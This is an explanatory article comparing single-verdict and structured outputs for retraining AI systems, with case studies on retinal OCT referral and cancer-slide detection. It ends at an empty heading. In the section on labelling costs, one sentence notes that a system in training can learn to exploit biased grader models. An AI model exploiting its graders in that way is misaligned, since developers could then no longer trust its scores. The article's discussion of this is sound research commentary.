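# Single-verdict and structured outputs for retraining AI systems

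## What a single verdict leaves out and what retraining needs

An AI system that reads a scan, solves an equation or reviews a contract can return its result in two broad forms. Verdict-only output is a single final answer (cancer or no cancer, x = 4, reject) with no account of the parts that led to it. Structured output gives separate parts that a person or a test can check one by one, such as a map of the tissue in the scan, the lines of the solution or a list of the clauses at fault. "Structured" does not refer to file format here, so a bare yes or no inside a JSON file is still verdict-only output. A part tied to a particular place in the input or a particular step in the work is a localised prediction.

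The choice between a single verdict and a structured output matters most when developers retrain a system to correct a mistake. Some researchers hold that a verdict-only system discards the information that would show what to repair. Others answer that verdicts cost little, exist in huge numbers and, given enough of them, are enough on their own to retrain the system. Both groups can cite real successes, partly because they are often talking about different things.

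The British driving test is an example of structured output. A candidate passes with no more than 15 driving faults ("minors") and no serious or dangerous ones. The government's guide *Car driving test* explains that candidates also get an email listing their faults. The guide covers skills such as junctions, following distance and reversing one at a time, and advises candidates to take their result to their instructor, who can then focus further lessons on the skills that need work. If the instructor knew only that the candidate had failed, they would have to teach everything again or take the candidate out for another drive to find the fault.

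### Output, feedback and construction

The examiner produces that list of faults as an output, and the learner driver uses it as feedback. In an AI system, the output and the feedback can be completely different, and the system's internal structure can differ from both.

Output is what the system gives its user. Feedback is the labels, scores or corrections that developers use to retrain the system. Construction is how the system gets from input to verdict. People may have specified an intermediate stage, or they may have let the model learn the whole path from input to verdict, which makes it an end-to-end model.

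An image model can produce structured output even if it has learned only from single verdicts. One such model scores every small patch of a picture and uses the highest score as its verdict on the whole. Its developers compare that verdict with a label, "tumour" or "no tumour", and nobody labels the patches. The patch scores still form a map when arranged by position. Language models that write out pages of reasoning are often trained in a similar way. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common training method, the reward is zero until the end and then depends on the final answer, often only on whether it is right or wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) explains.

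Feedback used in training can also be missing from what users see. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes an agent that gathers clinical information over several turns of dialogue. During training, each request for information earns credit according to how much it reveals. This credit ends with training, so users of the finished agent never see it.

Construction is the hardest of the three to judge from outside. In a two-stage system for eye scans, one network maps the tissue and a second decides on referral from the map alone, so an error in the map can change the decision. An end-to-end model can output a map that looks just as good beside a verdict that does not depend on it. Evidence about one of the three therefore does not transfer to the others. For example, an experiment showing that step-by-step feedback helps a model learn does not show that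 the model's users need to see steps.

### Near misses, narrow successes and wrong routes

A near miss is a wrong verdict reached by mostly correct work, such as a ten-line solution whose only mistake, in the last line, makes the answer wrong. A narrow success is a right verdict reached by a small margin, as when a classifier flags every scan that scores above 0.50 and gives a cancerous one 0.51. A right verdict by a wrong route is a correct final answer that rests on at least one wrong part. For example, a pupil might reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes. Training on verdicts alone treats a near miss the same as a hopeless attempt, and it rewards striking out the sixes as much as dividing properly.

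"Near miss" has an older and narrower meaning in AI. Around 1970 Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of toy blocks, and he used the phrase for an example that fails in only one respect. *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) describes how the program reached a usable definition of an arch from four scenes. It turned each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as one block supporting another or two blocks touching. The teacher first showed it an arch, and it stored the network. The second scene had the same blocks with the two uprights touching, and the teacher labelled it as not an arch. The program compared the two networks, found the contact between the uprights, and marked contact as forbidden. The third scene, also labelled as not an arch, lacked the support relations,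 so the program made support compulsory. The fourth scene had a wedge on top instead of a brick, and the teacher labelled it as an arch. The program then widened its description of the top to "prism", the smallest class it had that contained both shapes.

In *Lecture 15* of his 2010 MIT course, Winston contrasted his arch-learning program with methods that need thousands of examples and learn very little from each. His program could learn something definite from one example because the example differed from the stored arch in only one respect, so that difference had to be the reason for the verdict.

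The teacher supplied only verdicts. The program located the fault using its own description of the scene and the teacher's careful choice of what to show. It would have learned almost nothing from a heap of rubble with the same label, "not an arch", because rubble differs from an arch in many ways. People had also done part of the work in advance by equipping the program to recognise contact and support.

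Chess programs in Minsky and Papert's day attached a number to each move they examined. Minsky and Papert argued that a better program would return a description of the danger it had found, such as a square from which a knight could attack queen and rook together, so that the search could turn to moves that defend the square. They also suspected that no method of small numerical adjustments would ever find solutions for networks of many layers. They were wrong about this, since today's language models are many-layered networks that learn by such adjustments.

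### From a label to an update

Retraining begins with labelled examples, inputs paired with answers (labels) that someone considers correct. The model makes a prediction for each example, and a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the label, giving a larger number for a worse miss. The training program then calculates whether a small increase in each of the model's adjustable numbers, called weights, would raise or lower the loss. It changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this update many times.

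When a label is a single verdict, the loss depends only on the final answer, and the update has to reach everything that fed into it. Working out which part of that work caused the success or failure is called credit assignment. If a part has its own label, such as "this patch is fluid", the loss compares the prediction for that patch with the label, and the update goes straight to whatever produced the prediction.

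Retraining an end-to-end network adjusts each weight individually rather than spreading the correction equally. But the calculation finds small changes that would have moved the verdict, and those may not be where the mistake was. Suppose a network calls a healthy lung diseased because of a smudge from the scanner. It could correct this case by ignoring smudges or by becoming more reluctant to call any lung diseased, and the label "healthy" is consistent with both changes.

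*A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (Meek, 2016) distinguishes the possible causes of an error. Some errors disappear once a developer adds the correctly labelled case to the training set. Others remain, and the cause may be a wrong label, a learning method that fails to find a solution available to it, or a missing feature, meaning that the system cannot access the property that separates the cases. If two objects look identical to the system but carry opposite labels, one label may be wrong, or the objects may differ in a way the system cannot detect. Meek shows that no automatic procedure can in general tell these two causes apart, so a person has to examine the case.

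Reinforcement learning from a final score spreads credit more crudely. The model makes a rollout, one complete attempt at the task, and receives a reward R. In the basic form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, the update is

(R − b) × the sum, over all tokens, of ∇ log π(token | everything before it)

where tokens are the word fragments that the model writes, π is the probability that the model gave to each, ∇ marks the direction in weight space that would raise that probability, and b is a baseline, for instance the average reward. A single number, R − b, multiplies the whole sum. After a good result every token becomes more likely, and after a bad one every token becomes less likely, including the sensible ones. With several rewards in play at once the signal gets murkier still: *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) points out that the penalty for one error, spread over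 a whole response, can be outweighed by credit from the other rewards.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a model that answers "21" to an arithmetic question and is told only that 21 is wrong. This feedback doesn't show whether the model used the wrong order of operations or made an arithmetic mistake. For example, adding first in 5 + 2 × 3 gives 21, even though each individual calculation is correct. The post's remedy is to have a stronger model score each token of the attempt. In one trial, the student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The words that began the wrong line of reasoning received the heaviest penalties. The final answer received no penalty because it was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it.

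### Ten parts, one verdict

To get a sense of how much a verdict omits, suppose a judgement has ten independent parts, each right 95% of the time, and passes only if all ten are right.

- Chance of a pass: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599, or about 60%. About 40% fail.
- Chance of exactly one wrong part: 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.315.
- Share of failures with exactly one wrong part: 0.315 / 0.401 ≈ 79%.

Another 19% or so of the failures have two wrong parts, and just under 3% have more. Most failures here are near misses, but pass-or-fail marking doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

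Information theory measures the loss in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. A result that comes out one way with probability p carries an average of p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits.

- Pass or fail: 0.599 × 0.740 + 0.401 × 1.317 ≈ 0.97 bits.
- One part's mark: 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 ≈ 0.286 bits.
- All ten marks: 10 × 0.286 ≈ 2.86 bits.

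So the ten marks carry about three times as much information as the verdict, not ten times, because the mark for a part that is nearly always right carries little information on average. The missing 1.9 bits all come from failures. A pass in this example means that all ten parts were right, so the marks would add nothing. After a failure, they would add about 4.7 bits on average (1.89 / 0.401). In real tasks where a wrong route can still lead to a pass, the marks would add information after a pass too.

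In the same example, verdicts can train a system because they favour right parts over wrong ones on average, though this takes many attempts. Each of the ten parts is a choice, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With a baseline of 0.6, every choice gets a push of +0.4 after a pass and −0.6 after a failure. Any given part of a failed judgement was right with a probability of about 88%, so most of the pushes after a failure penalise parts that were right. Over many attempts, though, a right part shares in a pass 63% of the time (0.95⁹) and gets an average push of about +0.03, while a wrong part always leads to a failure and gets −0.6.

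A developer can also recover the missing information by restarting the work partway through. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes a method called VinePPO that pauses at an intermediate point, lets the model finish several times from there and records how often it succeeds. In the ten-part example, a judgement with four right parts behind it goes on to pass about 74% of the time. A right fifth part raises that to 77% and a wrong one drops it to zero, which locates the error without anyone marking individual parts. The method needs extra computing at every point tested. It also needs a task that can be rerun, such as a maths problem, so it can't be used on the course of a patient's illness.

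### When more bits do not help

Thinking Machines cite results from the team behind Qwen, a family of language models, on a set of competition maths problems. Reinforcement learning brought a model to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while token-by-token scores from a teacher model brought it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. The improvement can't be attributed to the detail of the feedback alone, because the teacher was a more capable model and its scores passed on knowledge that no verdict on the student's own work contains.

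Labels on parts also cost money. Suppose marking one part takes as much effort as giving one verdict. Ten judgements then provide 2.86 bits if they mark the ten parts of a single case, or about 9.7 bits if they are verdicts on ten different cases. By this crude measure, the marks are better value only if all ten together cost less than about three verdicts. Verdicts often cost less than this comparison assumes, because they already exist in medical records or come from an automatic test. Marks from a second model cost less than marks from a person, but *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such models can be biased or badly calibrated, and that the system in training can learn to exploit them. A trustworthy check of the final answer is harder to exploit.

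Bits measure how unpredictable the labels are, not how useful they are, so a completely unpredictable label counts in full even if it describes an irrelevant part. If the ten parts that people chose leave out the property that decides the case, the system is missing a feature in Meek's sense, and no number of marks on those ten will supply it. For example, Winston's program could never have learned that an arch needs a certain colour if its descriptions could not record colour.

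The parts a model shows with its verdict may also have played no role in that verdict. A model that outputs a tissue map may have relied on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image. Correcting the map will then improve the map but not the verdict. In the two-stage eye system, correcting the map can change the decision because the second network receives only the map.

### Confidence scores as a middle option

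A verdict with a score attached gives more information than a bare verdict but less than a full set of parts. If the threshold is 0.5, a classifier that returns 0.51 for one scan and 0.97 for another gives both the same verdict, but the scores show that the first only narrowly passed. Most classifiers already compute these scores, so reporting them takes little extra computation. The scores also help with retraining. In uncertainty sampling, developers send the cases the model is least sure of to a human labeller first, so the labelling budget goes to cases where the model's boundary between yes and no is still poorly fixed.

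Feedback can also be graded. In knowledge distillation, one model learns from another. The original method used what RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* calls soft labels, which give the student the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of the one correct token used in ordinary training. If the teacher puts 60% on "cat" and 35% on "kitten", the student learns that "kitten" would have been nearly as good.

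A confidence score does not show which part of a judgement is doubtful, so a score of 0.6 for the ten-part judgement could reflect doubt about any of the ten parts. A near miss can also get a high score if the model did not detect its error. The score's reliability also depends on its calibration. If the scores are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the cases scored 0.9 turn out positive.

For some training, it may be enough to grade an attempt without identifying which parts were good or bad. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) compared rewards for an AI agent on multi-turn retail tasks. The untrained model scored about 0.52 on a held-out measure. Training on pass or fail lowered the average to 0.484, while a graded reward spread evenly over the whole attempt raised it to 0.563. Cutting that reward to three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of the advantage over pass or fail. The paper attributes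 the advantage to cases where every attempt would otherwise score zero, since any grading helps there. Concentrating the reward on individual turns should have assigned credit more precisely, but it brought the average down to 0.510. These are averages over five training runs, and the runs with the three-level reward alone ranged from 0.475 to 0.611, so the smaller gaps are unreliable.

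## Retinal scans: mapping the tissue before deciding on referral

The two-stage eye system in the previous section simplifies a real one, which the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built to decide how urgently a patient needs specialist care. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the system. When it failed on a new type of scanner, the team repaired it by retraining only one of its two stages. That repair is some of the best evidence for structured systems, although the team did not run the comparison needed to show how much the structure helped.

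The system reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans. OCT works like ultrasound but measures reflected near-infrared light instead of sound. It produces a 3D image of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, with detail down to about five thousandths of a millimetre.

Scans vary because diseases look different from patient to patient and because different scanners produce different images of the same tissue. An end-to-end network has to learn both kinds of variation together. De Fauw and colleagues argued that this would typically take millions of labelled scans, so they used a separate network for each kind.

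### Two networks and five maps

The first network maps the scan by giving every voxel (a 3D pixel) one of 15 labels. The labels cover normal anatomy, signs of disease such as fluid inside the retina, and three types of artefact, such as the gap left by a blink. Ophthalmologists marked out the tissues by hand to create the training labels. A full scan has 128 slices, so they marked only about three per scan, choosing slices that showed the disease well. This let them cover 877 scans for roughly the work of marking 21 completely.

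The second network takes only the map as input and gives a probability for each of four referral decisions (urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only), along with probabilities for individual diagnoses. It learned from 14,884 scans of 7,621 patients, and the first network produced the maps for all of them. The labels came from an automated search of clinical notes, and ophthalmologists and optometrists also reviewed the scans. The system therefore learned from localised labels on a small set of scans and verdicts on a set 17 times larger.

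Parts of a scan can be too unclear for anyone to identify the tissue, but a single map doesn't show this because every voxel gets a label. The team therefore trained five copies of the first network, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training scans. The five maps agree where the image is clear and differ where more than one reading is plausible, so a doctor can see which part of the scan is in doubt. A confidence score on the verdict can't show this. Agreement is weaker evidence, because copies trained on the same labels can all make the same mistake. Five copies of the second network then process each map, and the system averages the 25 results.

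### The same accuracy without a map

De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 new patients. They determined the correct referral from each patient's later records, which were unavailable at the first visit. The system chose the wrong referral for 55 patients, an error rate of 5.5%. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same scans. The two best specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, not significantly different from the system's, and the other six experts did significantly worse. Five of the eight performed about as well as the system once they also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes. The system never recommended observation only for a patient who needed urgent referral.

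The team also trained an end-to-end network that went straight from the raw scan to the referral decision. It had almost the same design as the second network and about the same number of weights, and it was trained on the same 14,884 labelled cases. Its error rate was also 5.5%.

The map therefore didn't improve accuracy on the original scanner, and marking the slices by hand was extra work. The end-to-end network didn't need millions of scans either. It used training settings that the team had chosen for the two-stage system, so it might have done slightly better with its own. The team took the tie as support for their design, since the map had other benefits, such as easier retraining for a different scanner, and didn't make the decisions worse.

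### Retraining for another maker's scanner

All the scans so far came from machines made by Topcon. Moorfields also used Heidelberg Engineering's Spectralis, whose images have higher contrast and show the layer beneath the retina more sharply. The team first ran the unchanged system on Spectralis scans from 116 patients, and it got 54 of them wrong (46.6%).

The maps showed that the errors began in the first network. It had labelled unfamiliar-looking tissue as extra layers of retina, and its five copies produced very different maps of the same scan. A list of wrong referrals could not have shown whether the system had mislabelled the tissue or drawn the wrong conclusion from correct labels.

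Ophthalmologists then marked 527 slices from 152 other Spectralis scans, about as many slices as in 11 complete Spectralis scans. The team retrained the first network on these scans and the original 877 together. They also gave it a short initial branch for each machine, which can compensate for differences between the devices. They did not change the second network.

On the same 116 patients, the system now made four errors (3.4%). Five retina specialists, who also had the photographs and notes, made between two and four errors each. The second network needed no new referral labels because fluid has the same label in a map from either machine. What it had learned from Topcon patients about which tissue patterns need urgent care still applied.

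The team also tested the system on only 61 scans from a third scanner, the Cirrus made by Zeiss. The original system made ten errors (16.4%), and the system made six (9.8%) after its first network was retrained with six hand-marked Cirrus scans. This difference could be chance.

### The comparison that the team did not run

The fall from 54 errors to four on the Spectralis is far too large to be chance. But the 3.4% error rate is imprecise, because four errors in 116 patients give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 9%. The retrained system may therefore be better or worse on the Spectralis than on the Topcon.

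A larger gap is that, according to the Methods and the supplement, the team trained and tested the end-to-end network only on Topcon scans, never on Spectralis scans. The experiment shows that retraining one stage can be enough, but not that retraining an end-to-end network would have taken more work.

An end-to-end network might also have kept most of what it had learned. The team could have given it a separate branch for each machine and retrained it on Spectralis scans with referral labels. Moorfields already had many patients' outcomes on file, so those labels might have taken less work than marking slices by hand. But a referral decision has only four options, so it carries at most two bits of information, while a marked slice has labels for about 229,000 voxels. Neighbouring voxels usually share a label, so the slice carries far less information than 229,000 independent labels would,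 but still much more than two bits. A fair test would give both designs the same number of expert hours and compare their errors on the same patients.

The claim that the repair needed no new referral labels may also need qualifying. The team used another 112 Spectralis scans to choose the design and settings. The Methods section includes these among the hand-marked scans, but a supplementary table lists their labels as referral decisions. If the table is right, the team used new referral labels in development, though not in training.

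The experiment also cannot separate the effects of output, feedback and construction, because the same system shows a map, learns from labels on the map and bases its decision on the map alone. Basing the decision only on the map allowed the team to leave the second network unchanged.

### What the map leaves out and how people read it

De Fauw and colleagues pointed out that a map with one label per voxel may leave out information a diagnosis needs. For example, their map puts all the normal layers of the retina into a single class, so it cannot show the thickness of the nerve fibre layer, which matters in glaucoma. Retraining the second network would not help, because it never receives the scan. This is a missing feature in Meek's sense. Concept bottleneck models, which pass named concepts to the final stage instead of tissue labels, can have the same problem. The team suggested allowing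 several labels per voxel or adding continuous measurements, such as the degree of inflammation.

A map can also mislead the person reading it. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (2024), Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues gave 30 Moorfields optometrists 30 cases each, many chosen because the system's output was wrong or ambiguous. The optometrists agreed with the reference diagnosis 81% of the time without AI, 75% when they saw the system's diagnosis, and 68% when they saw both the diagnosis and the map. They also reported trusting the AI more when they had the map.

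In one case the system correctly called an eye normal, but its map showed small patches of membrane on the retina's surface. Seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed a membrane. The second network had trained on thousands of automatic maps, including their errors, so it may have learned to ignore such patches. The optometrists had only basic training on the maps. These percentages come from unusually hard cases and would probably differ in an ordinary clinic.

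### The system in high-street practices

A later trial, HERMES, tested the Moorfields-DeepMind system on scans from British optometry practices. *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system could process scans from only 204 of 396 participants. A longer report on the trial, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (2025), explains that the system supported only two of the scanner brands in the practices. Even then, 30% of the images had an unsuitable size or format. The system's tissue map means the same thing on every scanner, but the software can produce it only from files it can process.

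Among the patients it could assess, the system identified 96% of those who needed a referral. It correctly cleared only 20% of those who did not, but this group was small, and the confidence interval runs from 8% to 37%. It identified 74% of the patients who needed an urgent referral and correctly ruled out 90% of those who did not. Sharma and colleagues think the system's weaker performance against hospital specialists probably reflects the difference between clinical judgement and fixed referral rules. The specialists also knew the patient's history and preferences, while the system had only the scan.

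The system made no unnecessary referrals when judged by its own rules. A better tissue map would not correct rules that send too many people to hospital, but developers of a two-stage system can change the rules without retraining the first network. The rules were only part of the problem, because the system detected 68% of the diagnoses in the clinical reference standard and still only 83% when the researchers used a standard based on its rules.

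### Foundation models and the map today

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network that learns from huge numbers of unlabelled images before developers adapt it to a particular task. RETFound, an early example for the retina, consists of two models, one trained on 904,170 retinal photographs and the other on 736,442 OCT images, according to *FunduSegmenter* (2025).

Developers can obtain a diagnosis from such a network by freezing it and training only a final layer on labelled cases. De Fauw's team instead retrained the part that reads the image and kept the part that makes the decision. Freezing the image-reading part reduces the number of labels needed when the task changes, but the features it passes on are unnamed, so a doctor can't check them.

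Researchers still use explicit maps, but a diagnosis no longer has to depend on them. In *MIRAGE*, Morano, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) used maps to train a foundation model. They assembled 261,184 sets, each with an OCT scan, a matching infrared image and an automatically drawn map of the retinal layers. They then hid parts of all three and trained the model to fill in the gaps.

Morano and colleagues then compared models on nine OCT diagnosis tasks using AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. MIRAGE averaged 0.956 and RETFound 0.944. The maps may not explain this lead, because MIRAGE also learned from infrared images and from different patients. MIRAGE did worse than its rivals at distinguishing two diabetic eye conditions. Morano and colleagues attributed this to its training data, in which under 2% of scans came from diabetic patients,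 compared with at least 85% for RETFound's OCT model.

Some verdicts may not need specialised training on retinal images. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) compared RETFound, which has 303 million weights, with general image models with 23 to 87 million on four classification tasks. The smaller models came close to the best results on most tasks. The paper recommends specialised models only for fine distinctions where some classes are very rare.

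Developers still build maps as a final output, for instance to measure tissue, and these maps can be inaccurate on a new scanner. *SD-RetinaNet* (2025) tested maps of retinal disease on scanners from makers absent from training. When trained only on Spectralis scans, its best version reached a Dice score of 0.45 on other makers' machines. This score measures the overlap between a predicted region and the correct one, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The paper describes the problem as unsolved. A two-stage system would face it in its first stage.

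Results for the cornea, at the front of the eye, are more encouraging. *ARCOS* (2026) mapped corneal layers on five OCT systems absent from its training data and located the boundaries more accurately than rival models on all five. Changing scanners does not always reduce accuracy on retinal scans either. Jeffry Hogg, who co-led a study of AI on Topcon and Spectralis scans, told The Ophthalmologist in January 2026 that the difference between the machines could have made the AI less accurate on one of them, but had not.

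## Cancer slides: learning from the diagnosis alone

At Moorfields, ophthalmologists only had to mark about three slices of a scan. Pathologists, who diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue on glass, work with much larger images. A digitised slide can have several billion pixels, and the cancer that decides the diagnosis may cover less than 1% of the tissue. Outlining the cancer on thousands of slides would take far more specialist time than any hospital can spare, but hospitals already have a written diagnosis for the cases those slides came from.

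In *Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images* (2019), Campanella, Hanna and colleagues trained cancer detectors on those diagnoses alone. At Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK) in New York, they collected 44,732 slides from 15,187 patients. The slides held prostate biopsies, skin samples, and lymph nodes from the armpits of people with breast cancer. The team excluded fewer than ten slides, because of heavy pen marks, and kept those with air bubbles, folds and blurring. The result is probably the strongest medical case for training on verdicts. Several team members, and MSK itself, had a financial interest in Paige, a company that later sold detectors trained this way.

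### Finding the tumour from the slide's label

The method, multiple-instance learning, treats a slide as a bag of small square tiles. Only the bag has a label. If the slide is free of cancer, so is every tile. If the slide has cancer, at least one tile must contain some, but the label doesn't show which.

1. Cut each slide into tiles of 224 × 224 pixels and discard the empty background.
2. Run the current model on every tile to get a probability of cancer.
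3. Pick the highest-scoring tile on each slide.
4. Compare that tile's score with the slide's label and update the model.
5. Start again with the updated model, which may now pick a different tile.

The loss is minus the logarithm of the top tile's score for a cancer slide, and minus the logarithm of one minus that score for a healthy slide. It is close to zero when the score matches the label and rises steeply as the score approaches the value for the opposite label. Campanella and colleagues gave cancer slides extra weight so that the model would miss fewer of them.

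Suppose a cancer slide has three tiles that score 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. The loss is −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.51, and the update raises the score of anything that looks like the second tile. Now suppose a healthy slide has tiles that score 0.05, 0.70 and 0.15. Its loss is −ln(1 − 0.70) ≈ 1.20, and the update lowers the score of anything that looks like its second tile. The other four tiles don't affect either update.

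Now suppose that the second tile of the cancer slide shows only a fold in the tissue and the tumour is in the third. The update teaches the model that folds are a sign of cancer, and that slide's label can't correct the error. Only healthy slides with folds can do so, when a fold gets the top score and the update lowers it. Credit assignment on one slide therefore depends on having many other slides.

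Using the highest tile score as the verdict is also fragile, since one wrongly scored tile can turn a healthy slide positive. The team added a second network that combines information from the ten most suspicious tiles to reach a verdict. This raised the AUC for prostate cancer from 0.986 to 0.991 but did not significantly change it for the other two cancers.

### How many slides it took

On slides held back for testing, the full system reached an AUC of 0.991 for prostate cancer, 0.988 for basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer) and 0.966 (also given in the paper as 0.965) for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The team estimated that pathologists could skip 65–75% of slides without missing a patient with cancer, but they seem to have chosen the cut-offs using the test results, so the system might do less well at a new hospital.

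To see how much data the method needs, Campanella and colleagues trained prostate models on between 100 and 8,000 slides and evaluated them all on the same 2,000 others. The error was starting to level off at 8,000 slides but was still falling. They concluded that good performance generally takes at least 10,000 slides. This figure is a rule of thumb rather than a measured threshold, because the experiment stopped at 8,000 and the skin and breast models each learned from only about 7,000 slides (70% of their data). The total of 44,732 slides also includes 12,727 prostate slides from other institutions that the team used only for testing.

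Testing on those outside slides lowered the prostate model's AUC by about 6 points, mostly because of extra false alarms. Rescanning 1,274 of MSK's own slides on another manufacturer's scanner lowered it by about 3 points. These drops aren't directly comparable to the eye system's 46.6% error rate on an unfamiliar scanner, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks its cases. If a new scanner raised every score by the same amount, false alarms would increase but the AUC would not change.

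### Outlined tumours against bare diagnoses

The best-known part of the paper compares models trained on two kinds of data. CAMELYON16, a public collection of lymph node slides, has 270 training slides on which experts outlined the tumours. Campanella and colleagues used these slides to train a model closely based on the winner of the CAMELYON16 competition. They then tested that model and their own on the test slides from CAMELYON16 and from their own collection.

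| Training data | AUC on CAMELYON16 | AUC on MSK slides |
|---|---|---|
| 270 slides with outlined tumours | 0.930 | 0.727 |
| MSK slides with diagnoses only | 0.899 | 0.965 |

Both models did worse on slides from outside the collections they were trained on. The model trained on outlines lost 20 points, compared with about 7 for the model trained on diagnoses. The team took this as evidence that training on small, carefully annotated collections doesn't prepare a model for ordinary hospital work.

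Using the outlines, the team drew at least 1,000 labelled tiles from every CAMELYON slide, more than 200,000 in total, while the MSK training set had roughly 7,000 diagnoses. But tiles from one slide share a patient, a staining and a scanner, so thousands of them show less variety than a few dozen new slides would. The MSK slides were more varied, and included samples frozen during surgery and tissue from patients who had already had chemotherapy.

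The cross-test can't show that diagnoses are better labels than outlines, because the type of label, the number of slides and the hospitals they came from all changed together. To separate these effects, the team could have trained their method on the 270 CAMELYON slides without the outlines, or paid for outlines on some of the MSK slides. The result does support the claim that giving up outlines can be well worth it if that lets a developer use some 25 times as many slides from a more varied source.

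Expert outlines can also be wrong. In *Comprehensive Benchmark Dataset for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer Sections*, Ling, Lei and colleagues (2025) rechecked 1,399 slides from CAMELYON16 and its successor. They found wrong slide labels and many inaccurate outlines, including a tumour that the annotators had missed, and they removed 49 slides as unusable or ambiguous.

### Mistakes that were really wrong labels

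The tile scores also form a heat map of where the model detects cancer, so training on diagnoses alone still gives a localised prediction.

Specialist pathologists reviewed every error the MSK models made on the test slides. Campanella and colleagues print heat maps for some of these cases, but the only materials they list for the reviewers are the model's prediction and the full pathology report, so the reviewers may not have used the maps. In the lymph node set, 23 of the apparent errors turned out to be wrong labels. Twenty-one slides labelled as cancer held no tumour that a pathologist could diagnose, although four of them looked suspicious, and two slides labelled as healthy contained cancer. Correcting these labels raised the breast AUC from 0.965 to 0.989. The abstract's claim of AUCs above 0.98 for all three cancers holds only after this correction.

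Many of the wrong labels came from using a diagnosis of the whole case as the label for one slide. The laboratory had scanned only some of each patient's slides, and the tumour could be on another slide or at a different depth in the tissue block. The training labels presumably had the same fault, but the models still learned well.

The corrected figure probably overstates the model's performance slightly. The pathologists re-read only the slides where the model and label disagreed, plus 20 correctly detected cancers per tissue type. If the model and label were both wrong about a slide, it was almost certainly still counted as a success. The pathologists also knew the model's predictions, which may have swayed them on borderline slides.

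### Learning from more than one tile

Part of the appetite for slides comes from the method itself. A slide may have tens of thousands of tiles, and each update uses one. Lu, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images*, replaced the top tile with a weighted average. Their method, CLAM, first turns every tile into a list of numbers (its features) with a network trained beforehand. A small attention network then gives each tile a weight, and the slide's summary is

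slide summary = Σ (attention weight of tile × features of tile)

with the weights adding up to 1. The verdict comes from this summary, so a single slide label now affects how the model treats every tile, in proportion to its weight. CLAM also uses the tiles with the highest and lowest weights as provisional examples for and against the diagnosis, and trains the model to tell the two groups apart. No person checks these provisional labels.

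CLAM reached an AUC of 0.953 with 899 lymph node slides, about 80% of them used for training. It needed around 289 training slides to pass 0.9 on that task, around 853 to distinguish two lung cancers, and only about 170 to reach 0.94 on three types of kidney cancer. The models trained on the full sets scored between 0.934 and 0.975 on new slides from a Boston hospital.

When Lu and colleagues cut the lymph node training set to a quarter, CLAM's average AUC on the Boston slides was 30.1% higher than that of the top-tile method. Even if CLAM had been perfect, the top-tile method could not have scored much above 0.77, well below the 0.930 that 270 outlined slides gave on CAMELYON16. This suggests that, with so few slides, the control missing from the MSK cross-test would very likely have shown outlines beating diagnoses under the 2019 method. CLAM narrows the gap without any new kind of label.

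### Pathology foundation models

Foundation models like RETFound then reduced the number of labels needed further. In *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection*, Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) trained a network called Virchow on about 1.5 million unlabelled MSK slides. They then trained a much smaller network on top of it to detect cancer in many tissues at once, using one label per specimen. They compared it with Paige's commercial detectors, which had been trained by multiple-instance learning on far more labels from a single tissue.

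Paige's prostate product was trained on 66,713 tissue blocks and scored an AUC of 0.995. The Virchow detector scored 0.980 after training on 35,387 labelled samples from all tissues, of which 2,829 were prostate specimens. For breast cancer, Paige's product scored 0.992 with 44,588 specimens and the Virchow detector scored 0.985 with 1,626. The Virchow detector came close with around 4% as many labels for each tissue, but in prostate it was four times as likely to rank a random healthy sample above a random cancerous one (2% against 0.5%). It did better than Paige's products on some rare variants. It needs fewer labelled slides but not fewer slides overall, because the variety that Campanella's team got from thousands of diagnoses now comes from a million and a half images without diagnoses.

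Small tumours remain hard to detect. They made up 45.2% of the cancers that the Virchow detector missed in a curated set of cases, and they accounted for all six confirmed misses in the 2019 prostate test. When the tumour fills one tile in ten thousand, a slide label does very little to help find it. Bigger foundation models may not fix this. *Comparative Analysis of Pathology Foundation Models for Automated Detection* reports that results in one large benchmark depended on the task and hardly at all on model size.

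### Region labels on the same slides

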